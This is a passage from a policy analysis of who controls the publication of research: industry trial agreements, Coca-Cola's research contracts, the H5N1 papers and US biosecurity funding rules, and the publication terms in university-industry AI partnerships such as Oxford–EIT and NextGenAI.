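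In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined the protocols of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement, obtained from six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada and approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86%), the company had the right "to disapprove or at least review" a manuscript, and only 39 agreements placed no constraint on the authors.

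The 86% figure combines vetoes with ordinary rights of review, so it does not conflict with Mello's 85%. The researchers had planned to count the two separately but found the wording too ambiguous. An earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, half from the mid-1990s and half from 2004, tried to identify vetoes and found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Kasenda and colleagues then compared the protocols with the published papers. Among 268 trials with an accessible agreement and a published article, 197 articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles, statements suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials gave the company a right to review or disapprove publications. Readers could therefore rarely tell from a paper what rights the sponsor had.

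It is less clear whether the agreements kept results out of print. By April 2013, 61% of the trials with a company right to review or disapprove had been published as full journal articles, against 72% of those with no constraint. The unconstrained group had only 39 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. About 40% of all 647 trials had no full article, so many results went unpublished whatever the agreement's terms. The researchers did not ask investigators whether a company had used its rights, and the trials are now more than twenty years old.

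### Coca-Cola's research contracts

Contracts can give a sponsor power over results without giving it a veto. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) studied Coca-Cola, which says that researchers it funds control their own work and that it cannot prevent publication. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries. The replies ran to 87,013 pages and included five research agreements with North American universities.

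The agreements generally gave Coca-Cola the usual rights to comment on a paper, remove the company's confidential information and delay release, by up to 120 days in one contract. But several also let the company end a study without giving a reason, in one case on 15 days' notice.

Early termination terms mattered most in the contract for a Louisiana study of drinks and exercise. If Coca-Cola ended the study early, the research centre had to return the company's data and hand over all unfinished work. Any paper published before the final report also needed the company's written approval, although the contract said this approval did not cover the content. If Coca-Cola disliked early results, it could have stopped the study and collected the work before there was a paper to veto. A safety clause that limited only the right to block papers would leave the same gap, so researchers would also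 need the right to keep and publish results after termination.

Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that Coca-Cola had suppressed a study this way. But they had only five agreements, and the public bodies could withhold or redact documents. One co-author also co-directs the campaign group. Coca-Cola repeated to the BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication, and Nutrition Insight's *Suppressing science?* reports that the company also said the documents concerned research from before 2016.

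Researchers can sometimes get better terms by asking for them. Coca-Cola's draft agreement for a grant at the University of Toronto gave the company the right to "approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant or the related work. John Sievenpiper, a professor at the university, objected that this was very restrictive for an "unrestricted grant". After a long exchange of emails, Coca-Cola agreed to replace that right with a duty to consult in good faith.

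### The case for letting sponsors review trial papers

Sponsors argue that they know their products well and can catch real mistakes, and the Synthroid study gives them some support. The company criticised the study, and a medical journal article, *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations* (Wartofsky, 1997), also discussed its shortcomings. Rennie accepted that individual patients' levels of an important hormone had differed between products even though the averages were similar. The company's main statistical objection was that Dong's group had not subtracted the hormone that was already in patients' blood before the test. The FDA later adopted this correction for its own comparisons of levothyroxine, although those use healthy volunteers, whose thyroids make much more of the hormone than the patients' did.

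Boots could have raised its objections without a veto, by sending its comments to the researchers, as it did, and then publishing a reply. By blocking the paper, it prevented independent experts from judging whether those objections were sound.

Companies also have good reason to coordinate the publication of large trials, since one hospital's results can be misleading on their own. Kasenda and colleagues accept time-limited restrictions for this purpose. UT System tells its staff to insist on a time limit, and generally accepts a wait of 18 to 24 months for the combined results.

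Protecting patients' personal data is a stronger reason for checking a paper before release, because publication can't be undone. Stanford accepted that part of its disputed clause without complaint. But a reviewer can have identifying details removed without changing the conclusions, and a hospital's ethics board can do this as well as a sponsor can. A company can also use privacy as an excuse, so if it says a paper must wait to protect patients, someone else should check which details would identify them.

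## Bird flu papers and biosecurity terms in US research awards

In late 2011, the US government's advisers thought two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to print in full, but it had no power to stop either one. Boots, by contrast, had been able to block a paper that posed no such danger. The government responded by adding biosecurity conditions to research awards, first in 2012 and most recently in July 2026.

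### The two H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those who catch it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly all the known patients had been in close contact with infected poultry, because the virus does not pass easily between people.

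The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to find out whether the bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both found that it could. Kawaoka sent his paper to Nature, a British journal, and Fouchier sent his to Science, an American one.

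The results suggested that a natural H5N1 pandemic was possible, and they might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics feared that the full papers would show an adversary how to make one.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts in biology, law and security, to read both manuscripts. The board concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, adopted this advice.

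According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to control the papers. HHS had no legal authority over the journals, and it had already failed once to persuade a journal not to publish a worrying paper. Both journals delayed publication anyway, and many leading flu researchers paused similar experiments until January 2013.

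### The reversal

The board's plan would work only if scientists and health officials with a good reason could still get the missing details. No system for this existed, and creating one would have meant deciding who qualified, storing the information, and punishing anyone who passed it on, in many countries at once. Under a 2011 agreement, countries also share samples of flu viruses in return for the benefits of research on them, and some might have stopped sharing if they could not see the results. A small group of experts that the WHO convened in February 2012 recommended publishing both papers in full, and HHS eventually gave up on restricted access as unworkable in this case.

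On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its position after reading revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 it supported publication of Fouchier's after further revision. The board cited new information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and a classified security briefing. It also considered the effects on pandemic planning and international relations. It did not explain how much weight each factor had, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found the papers less dangerous than it had thought or found that redaction wouldn't work. One dissenter complained to NIH that the review process was flawed.

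Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June. Nature's editors had commissioned their own risk assessment and decided that in future they would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise, according to slides hosted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA (2021)), and an export licence seemed to be the only instrument available. The government treated sending the manuscript to Science as an export under a 2009 EU regulation meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The European Society for Virology complained in a letter that it was unclear whether the government would have allowed publication in a European journal (ESV (2015)).

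In mid-April 2012 Fouchier still planned to submit the revised paper without an export licence, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence at the end of April.

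In their letter, the virologists blame the licence for the seven weeks between the two papers. The licence probably explains only part of the gap, since the board had cleared Kawaoka's text as it stood but wanted changes to Fouchier's.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013, so similar Dutch studies would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling, finding that the lower court should not have heard the case once Erasmus had its licence. UNODA dates the annulment to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July. The courts never settled whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

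Many scientists called the requirement censorship. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, was more sympathetic in testimony to a National Academies committee. She argued that licensing offers an orderly legal process for deciding who should see information that authors have left out of a paper, and that needing a licence does not mean being refused one. The Dutch licence came within weeks of the board's decision, but the government could apply the requirement only after the research was finished, when Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference in Malta.

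### Conditions in research awards from 2012

NIH had funded both studies through a programme meant to find out how the virus might become more contagious, but it did not know that the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their papers. Its contract with Rotterdam required foreign recipients to follow NIH policies and the relevant US regulations, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, but the government had no working system of dual-use oversight that such a contract could enforce. The board had proposed one in June 2007, but successive administrations gave no official response until the H5N1 dispute, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

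The government issued its first policy on 28 March 2012, two days before the board reversed itself. It covered seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Each federal agency had to review the life science projects it funded, identify those that met the definition, and assess whether open access to their results would create a risk. If so, the agency had to agree on a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution and, where appropriate, write it into the grant or contract. For projects already under way, it could seek to change the award or ask the researchers to follow the plan voluntarily.

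According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a mitigation plan might settle the "venue and mode of communication" for the results, including the content, the timing and how widely they would be shared. An agency and a laboratory could therefore agree on how to release a risky result before anyone wrote the paper. But if the award gave the agency a right to review manuscripts for security, the research would probably lose its exemption from export controls, as the Congressional Research Service and Harris warned.

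If the plan was not enough, the agency could classify the research, end the funding or ask the authors to redact the paper. All three options were weak at the manuscript stage. Classification is hard to apply once a group has discussed its results with colleagues abroad. Ending the funding does not stop researchers from publishing what they have already found, and authors could refuse to redact.

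A second policy, in 2014, gave universities more of the work by requiring them to set up an institutional review entity, a committee that assesses projects and helps write the mitigation plan. Harris pointed out that the 2012 policy applied to proposals as well as funded projects, while the 2014 policy covered only research that was already funded. She doubted that universities would think about communication early enough.

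A third policy, published in 2024, combined oversight of dual-use research with oversight of research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. NIH announced in January 2025 how it would apply the policy to its grants. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes a ban on federal funding for the covered research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

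The people who would have had to run this system at universities were worried about it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but found its text ambiguous and expected universities to interpret the same rule differently. One said that those in charge "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also feared that research would move to places with less oversight, because the policy covered only federally funded work. The organisers invited them through professional networks, so they were not a representative sample, but their job was to explain the policy to scientists.

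The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 withdrew it and called for a revised or new policy. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. NIH announced its first steps in response on 7 May, in its *Implementation Update* (2025).

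### Why only six papers reached the board

By July 2016 the board had existed for more than a decade and had reviewed six manuscripts. The table follows the NIH list attached to Harris's testimony.

| Subject | Received | Board's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1918 flu virus (two papers) | September 2005 | Publish, and explain the benefits to public health | Published in Science and Nature |
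| Genetic diversity of the smallpox virus | November 2005 | Publish, with added context on safety and benefits | Published in Science |
| An experimental anthrax vaccine | November 2011 | Correct scientific weaknesses and avoid sensational wording | Published in Vaccine |
| H5N1 (two papers) | November 2011 | Redact; then, in March 2012, publish the revised versions | Published in Nature and Science |

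All six papers appeared, and except on H5N1 the board mostly asked for more explanation. In reviewing the vaccine paper, it partly shifted from assessing danger to assessing scientific quality, and advised that the paper would probably raise no significant concern once the authors had corrected the science. A sponsor with the same latitude could do what Boots did and present a dispute about methods as a question of safety.

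The number may be low because very few results are dangerous enough to need a review. Harris took this view and expected such papers to remain rare. NIH's review of its own projects under the 2012 policy supports this view. NIH found 785 projects using the listed pathogens and toxins and designated only ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Nature's editors sought a technical assessment of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk.

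The other explanation is that few people were looking. The board saw only the papers that officials sent it. An NIH official told the National Academies committee that an email from a worried author might eventually lead to a board review, but that the process was not transparent. Between 2004 and 2008, British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists and found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their work. In a 2011 survey of 127 journal editors, only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review.

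Harris added that everyone in the process had a reason to let papers through. Researchers need to publish, committee members may not want to obstruct colleagues who might later review their own projects, and agencies do not like to restrict work they chose to fund. The board had a conflict of interest too, because NIH paid for it and provided its staff.

The NIH count is better evidence than the six manuscripts because NIH checked every project that used a listed pathogen instead of waiting for someone to come forward. But NIH was judging its own choices, and the count left out work on unlisted pathogens. In 2001 an experiment on mousepox, a mouse virus that was not on the later list, unexpectedly produced a result with worrying implications for smallpox vaccines. The six manuscripts mainly reflect how seldom officials referred papers, so they are weak evidence of how many hazardous results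 AI policymakers should expect.

### The July 2026 policy

The White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It supersedes the 2024 policy and the oversight set out in 2012, 2014 and 2017. The earlier policies tried to manage risky research, but this one bans federal funding for the riskiest work.

Dangerous gain-of-function research is now defined by its consequences rather than by a list of pathogens. Research falls in this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge.

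Agencies may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that might lead to one of these outcomes, only after a review confirms that it does not meet the full definition. The policy excludes experiments in which experts would consider such an outcome technically possible but highly unlikely.

If the system is running by March 2027, a university virologist who applies to NIH that month must first state in writing whether her project meets either definition. The university attests that she has assessed it correctly, and a designated official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

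If a researcher thinks her project may qualify, she and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before she applies. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research they review. If NIH is considering the project for funding, she and the entity then prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

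These go to a single review body for the whole government, composed of officials and outside experts in subjects from microbiology to law enforcement. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited case, and the funding agency then decides. The policy calls this body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up. Harris's worry about the earlier board may therefore also apply to this one. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must report publicly each year.

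The mitigation plan becomes a condition of the award and must describe any changes to the experiments that keep them out of the banned category. It may also include cybersecurity measures, limits on access to the laboratory, and disclosure to journal publishers before the group submits a manuscript. The review entity checks the plan at least once a year. If the virologist gets a result that may meet the full definition, she must stop immediately and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours.

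The policy has few other rules on publication and does not require every funded researcher to send manuscripts to the government. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any conditions their award places on information, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. One broader sentence requires institutions to avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of life sciences research. It is unclear whether this covers scientific papers. If it does, it is a vague restriction of the kind Judge Greene rejected in Stanford's case.

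### Penalties and company-funded research

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the university. A university must confirm that its compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which could expose it to claims under the False Claims Act. By comparison, a university that breaches an ordinary company contract mainly risks losing that contract.

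Some duties extend to research that the government does not fund. A university with federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences projects against the policy's definitions. Each year it must report to its main federal life sciences agency any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that others fund. The agency will treat the information as proprietary where appropriate. A company sponsoring virology at such a university should expect the university to disclose the project, and the contract's confidentiality clause should allow this. The funding ban does not apply to the company's own money. An interagency group will consider whether to regulate privately funded work, but stopping all of it would need new legislation, according to the policy.

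The government also plans to check the researchers' statements. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the cases in which a researcher stated that a project did not qualify. This addresses a weakness of the earlier system, in which a paper reached the board only if someone raised it.

### Missing guidance

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to research institutions. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities and train their staff. Another passage gives heads of agencies 180 days for implementing guidance, so an agency could argue that it is not yet late.

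NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, promised guidance within the 120 days. It also kept all projects that NIH had flagged under the executive order on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. The projects were still paused in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. No implementing guidance appears to have come out by early December, so the pause has presumably continued.

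Some of these projects may have been waiting since mid-2025, much longer than any publication delay a university would accept from a company. When no one is in place to carry out a required review, the requirement becomes an indefinite ban. A contract that required clearance from a panel the parties had not yet appointed would have the same problem, unless it let the researchers go ahead after a fixed time.

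NIH is rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. A draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), open until 19 October, would extend the rules to all biohazards and strengthen the university committees that apply them, but cut requirements for low-risk work.

### Supporters and critics

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy an important milestone and the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. HHS also welcomed it. On its page *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, adds that the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish basic or applied research.

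The American Society for Microbiology replied that the policy's broad categories include research whose loss would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infectious disease and biosafety experts raised similar concerns about preparedness in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

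Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The vagueness comes partly from replacing the old list with an approach based on consequences, which Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) describes. A list is easy to apply but misses cases like the mousepox study. The new approach covers them, but two committees can reasonably disagree about whether a project "could" have serious effects. A university will tend to choose the stricter reading because five years of funding are at stake. The workshop participants had found even the 2024 text hard to apply, so the new policy depends heavily on guidance with worked examples.

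### AI models and the limits of the policy

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building a model that designs new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" (broadly, a country, institution or person that the government considers a security risk) takes part. It does apply when a proposal includes plans to make a model-designed agent that meets either definition. A university would probably still have to check the computational project, because the definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. But a group could design a harmful agent on a computer and publish the model without falling under the ban.

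The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious actors make pathogens. Monitoring may lead to rules later, but it does not give anyone the right to restrict a model now.

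The Dutch licence shows the drawback of waiting for the manuscript, because by then Fouchier had presented his work and officials had only a few months to choose between imperfect remedies. AI groups have even less time, because they often post a preprint and its code on the same day, without a journal editor to consult. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan and former member of the biosecurity board, told the National Academies committee that journals are badly placed to screen papers. He wanted funders to identify risky projects at the start and plan for them.

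The bug-finding project would have suited this approach. Before the university signed in September 2026, a small committee could have asked what harm the model might do to other companies' software. The risk was foreseeable without the finished paper, because a tool for finding flaws can find them in systems its users don't own. The committee could have agreed with the group and the company that the paper would describe the method in full and that the group would offer the code only to vetted applicants. The professor and the student would have known the terms before committing to the project, and the company could not have invented a safety objection after seeing an unwelcome result.

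Proposal review will not catch every hazard. The mousepox researchers were working on pest control, and an AI group studying something harmless may accidentally find a way around many models' safeguards. Review therefore needs a second step like the duty to stop and report. In AI, "stop" would have to mean a pause in sharing code and weights, because the danger lies in copies of files rather than a virus in a laboratory. A 24-hour deadline for telling the university seems reasonable, but the university would also need a deadline to answer.

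The H5N1 case supports early review more strongly than the mousepox case weighs against it. NIH had set out to learn how the virus could become more contagious, so the danger was foreseeable from the start, but nobody was responsible for asking about publication. AI projects that deliberately build attack agents are in the same position, and their proposals already describe the hazard.

Finding a competent committee may be harder. Imperiale thought few people were qualified to judge dual-use biology. A university's AI experts may also be close colleagues of the applicant or have second jobs at the sponsor. The 2026 requirement that committee members have no conflict of interest in the work they review would exclude many of these experts. A computer science department might have to borrow reviewers from another university, and the contract would have to let them see the sponsor's confidential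 information.

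## Publication terms in joint AI research by universities and companies

A committee reviewing a company-funded AI project needs to know what rights the company already has over the results. Most of the large AI partnerships keep their contracts secret, so outsiders have only press releases and policy pages. The partnerships that do describe their publication terms either promise openness or use the ordinary patent clause, and none mentions a review for serious harm.

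### Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and OpenAI

Berkeley's AI research lab, BAIR, launched its Open Research Commons in 2019 with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing. Facebook AI (2019) planned up to eight projects a year for five years, each with a student, a professor and a company researcher. A committee of Facebook scientists would identify the projects, and the company expected the teams to publish all the research and open-source the code. Berkeley and its commercial partners share the intellectual property, according to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*. Microsoft is also a partner, and Microsoft Research supports doctoral students and supplies cloud computing.

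An expectation is weaker than a contractual promise. The announcements do not give the companies' fees or mention any right to read drafts. If joint ownership follows the US default for copyright, any owner can license the code to the public without asking the others. Nobody could then block a release, whether for commercial or safety reasons.

IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which the two announced in 2017 (MIT). The lab's scientists were to publish their work and contribute to open-source software, and MIT wanted faculty and students to start companies based on the lab's work. IBM and MIT jointly own the intellectual property, but IBM has an option to buy out MIT's share, according to BusinessLive's *IBM to explore artificial intelligence in partnership worth over $200m with MIT* (2017).

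A buyout would not give IBM a veto over papers, because owning a patent does not stop anyone from describing the invention. But if IBM owned all the copyright in the code, MIT's researchers would need the company's permission to release the program that goes with their paper. The public statements give no review period or maximum delay. Because MIT is a private university, state public-records laws do not help outsiders get the contract.

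Companies can join an industrial affiliate programme at Stanford by paying an annual fee to a group of professors, without commissioning a particular project. The Stanford AI Lab charges $250,000 a year, according to its *Affiliates* page, and the lab has listed Google among the members. Stanford's published policy, *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019), requires programmes to make results available to members and non-members alike. If a programme gives its members results through a password-protected site, the public must be able to get them too. Members receive no special rights to intellectual property, and the faculty choose the topics.

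Under Stanford University's *Guidelines*, a company that wants a specific project must use a sponsored research agreement rather than a membership agreement. Membership agreements are largely non-negotiable, which protects professors from the pressure a single large sponsor can apply. Members can still influence what the faculty study. A 2024 membership document from the Stanford Center for AI Safety offered companies paying $300,000 a year a place on the board of advisers and a chance to help define a flagship project.

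The Stanford Center for AI Safety now charges industry affiliates between $50,000 and $300,000 a year and releases all its research and software under open-source models, according to its *Industry Affiliates Program*. The 2024 document was more careful because it applied the open-source rule only to software that researchers chose to release. Under the current wording, a group that built a tool for defeating many models' safeguards would have no stated reason to withhold the code. A safety review could borrow a rule from Stanford University's *Openness in Research*, which prevents reviewers from objecting to a paper as a whole by requiring anyone who claims that it reveals confidential information to identify the sentences that do so.

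Some Stanford arrangements are less uniform. Founding members of its institute for human-centred AI, including Google, get customised collaborations on particular projects (Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*). Professors may also know little about the terms. The student newspaper contacted 18 faculty members of the AI Lab about the affiliate programme, and all of them were unaware of it, did not reply or declined to comment (The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*).

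OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium is the least informative of the four because its announcement gives no publication terms. In March 2025 the company promised $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models to 15 institutions, most of them universities (OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025)). Michigan's deal includes joint projects with OpenAI, credits for using its models, and money to buy computing from any provider (University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*). Michigan usually lets sponsors review papers but not approve them. That rule presumably applies to the joint projects, though the university's announcement does not confirm it.

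A University of Oxford centre decides who gets NextGenAI grants, which fund projects that researchers carry out with OpenAI (University of Oxford's *What the OpenAI collaboration means for you*). The university also planned a programme on the social effects of generative AI, which OpenAI would help fund (University of Oxford, 2025). OpenAI would be helping to pay for research on its own kind of product, as Synthroid's maker did. The public description of the programme does not cover whether OpenAI may read the papers before they are published.

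### Oxford and the Ellison Institute

The fullest clause from any of these partnerships is in guidance that Oxford wrote for its researchers. The university has a 15-year research alliance with the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), founded by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, that covers AI and four other areas. EIT pays at least the full cost of each project and owns the results, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-EIT Strategic Alliance Agreement*. Researchers may still use the results in teaching and research.

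The university must send EIT a paper 30 days before submitting it, or 12 days before for a poster, presentation or abstract. EIT has 25 days to respond to a paper and seven days for the shorter items. It can require the university to remove EIT's confidential information, which for this purpose excludes the results, or it can delay publication by up to 90 days to protect intellectual property. If EIT misses its deadline, the university may publish. For a paper sent on 1 March 2027, EIT would have until 26 March to respond, and a 90-day delay, if it ran from that date, would end on 24 June.

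EIT owns the project's intellectual property, and the confidentiality section treats information in that property as EIT's secret. This would give EIT a hidden veto over publication, like those in some companies' first drafts, but the publication procedure stops EIT from deleting results. Researchers may also discuss their results in university seminars and lectures at any time.

Oxford's guidance covers papers, posters, abstracts and theses, but not the release of code or model weights. The university may sub-license results for teaching and research, but generally may not pass them to commercial users. An ordinary open-source licence lets anyone use the code commercially, so a research group would probably need EIT's agreement to issue one. EIT could therefore keep hazardous code private, but it could also withhold harmless code to protect its business.

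When a project reaches agreed milestones, EIT also pays the university bonuses of 10% of the project's cost for moderate success, 40% for significant success and 150% for extraordinary success. These payments could make the university less willing to back a professor who found something wrong with the technology. In the Synthroid dispute, UCSF gave way to the company even though it had no such bonus to gain.

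The template for new projects has one security check: before the research begins, staff must ask whether export controls or Britain's National Security and Investment Act apply to the planned work. This check covers only legal requirements, but a method for defeating AI safeguards might be dangerous to publish even if it breaks neither set of rules.

EIT separately funds a doctoral programme on the fundamentals of AI, in which the university normally owns the students' results. The alliance's terms replace the normal ones if an alliance project names the student, or if EIT leads any part of the student's own project. The thesis must then also go to EIT for review. If it contains EIT's confidential information, the university must remove that information or bind the examiners to secrecy and restrict access to the thesis.

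### A contract based on training data

Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, propose a contract template specifically for machine learning. Two work at Yale and the third at eBay. The template comes from a project that began in 2024, when a university team wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of private transcripts from an online marketplace. The lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months. The first draft, written by the company, gave the company ownership of all results, software and methods developed during the research.

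The researchers ended the dispute by defining "The Science" in the contract. The definition covers equations, model architectures, descriptions of algorithms and figures that contain no company data. It also covers untrained models and models trained only on public or simulated data. The university owns all of this and can publish it. Any model trained on the company's data belongs to the company, and the university may use it only to run evaluations and report the findings.

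The company has 30 days to check a paper for its own confidential information and can ask for up to 90 more days if something is patentable. It cannot stop publication by calling the science confidential, because the contract already defines the science as not confidential. These terms handle confidential inputs well because both sides know in advance which files they can release, and a company that keeps all the trained weights on its own computers can check whether any have left.

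The template works less well for hazards, because a model's danger does not depend on who owned its training data. If the bug-finding group had signed this contract, the weights trained on the company's bug reports would stay private, which would probably be safer. But if another group trained a biological design model entirely on public data, its weights would count as science, and the company could not object to their release. The template also commits the university to releasing training code under a permissive licence, so a group that wanted to give dangerous code only to vetted applicants would first have to amend the contract.

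Bergemann and colleagues argue that companies already follow this division internally, since Google and OpenAI published the methods behind several famous models but withheld the weights. The papers describing those methods date from 2016 to 2023, and Google's practice had changed by 2025.

| Partnership | Funding | Company review | Longest delay | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIR Open Research Commons | Company contributions, amounts not announced | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
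| MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab | $240 million over ten years | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
| Stanford AI Lab affiliates | $250,000 a year per member | None; members and the public have equal access | None | None |
| NextGenAI | $50 million across 15 institutions | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
| Oxford and EIT | At least full project cost, plus bonuses | 25 days to object | 90 days after EIT's notice | Check for export control and national security law |
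| Marketplace contract behind the Yale template | Not disclosed | 30 days | 90 days for patents, beyond the review | None described |

### What records requests have revealed

Several NextGenAI members are state universities, and the public can often request their contracts. Most requests so far have concerned chatbot purchases. In October 2025 a Bloomberg journalist asked the University of Connecticut for its contracts with OpenAI and its monthly ChatGPT usage (UConn's *FOI #25-442* (2025)). Starbridge, which sells data on public purchasing, lists a January 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California State University, but it covers ChatGPT services for the campuses, not research.

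*Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) reports that faculty at the University of Colorado Boulder used public records requests to read their university's technology contracts, and that a petition then led administrators to delay introducing ChatGPT. No NextGenAI research agreement appears to have become public this way. A request to Michigan or Ohio State might produce one, since similar requests uncovered Coca-Cola's research contracts, but universities can usually withhold trade secrets.

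### Credits, second jobs and terms of service

A company can influence AI research without any publication clause. Large experiments need more computing than most universities can afford. Berkeley scholar David Evan Harris points out in CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?* that companies that censor nothing can still affect which subjects get attention.

A company that donates computing credits has no right to read the paper before publication, but the credits run out and the researchers may want more. Michigan's lead on the OpenAI partnership expected the first projects to last about a year, with more rounds if the collaboration went well (Concentrate's *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education*). A professor planning a paper on flaws in OpenAI's models would know that further support might depend on the company's goodwill. Michigan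 reduced the risk of such pressure by getting some of the support as money it can spend with any provider, since credits for one company's models can't be used elsewhere.

Professors who also work for a company sometimes help arrange its partnership with the university. When the Commons began, Jitendra Malik was both a research director at Facebook and a founding director of BAIR, and Facebook credited dual-affiliated professors with helping create the Commons. The terms may have been so open because Malik knew what both sides needed. But a university should not leave the negotiation to someone the company employs. Oxford's alliance with EIT includes standard terms for people who work part-time for each side, though the university's summary does not explain which employer's publication rules prevail.

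Researchers may need a company's consent to study its product even when the company isn't funding them. Social media companies usually make researchers sign a data use agreement before downloading posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman's team found no rule that would prevent a company from using such terms to stop a paper. Terms of service for AI models commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. The company can close a researcher's account without a hearing, and researchers outside its partnerships have no contract under which to contest the closure.

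Companies can also control a study through its design. For a project on the 2020 US election, Meta chose two academic leads who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed its approval. The outside observer whom the project appointed called this "independence by permission". According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. Without access to Meta's systems, a referee would have struggled to discover them.

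### Google and the 2020 language model paper

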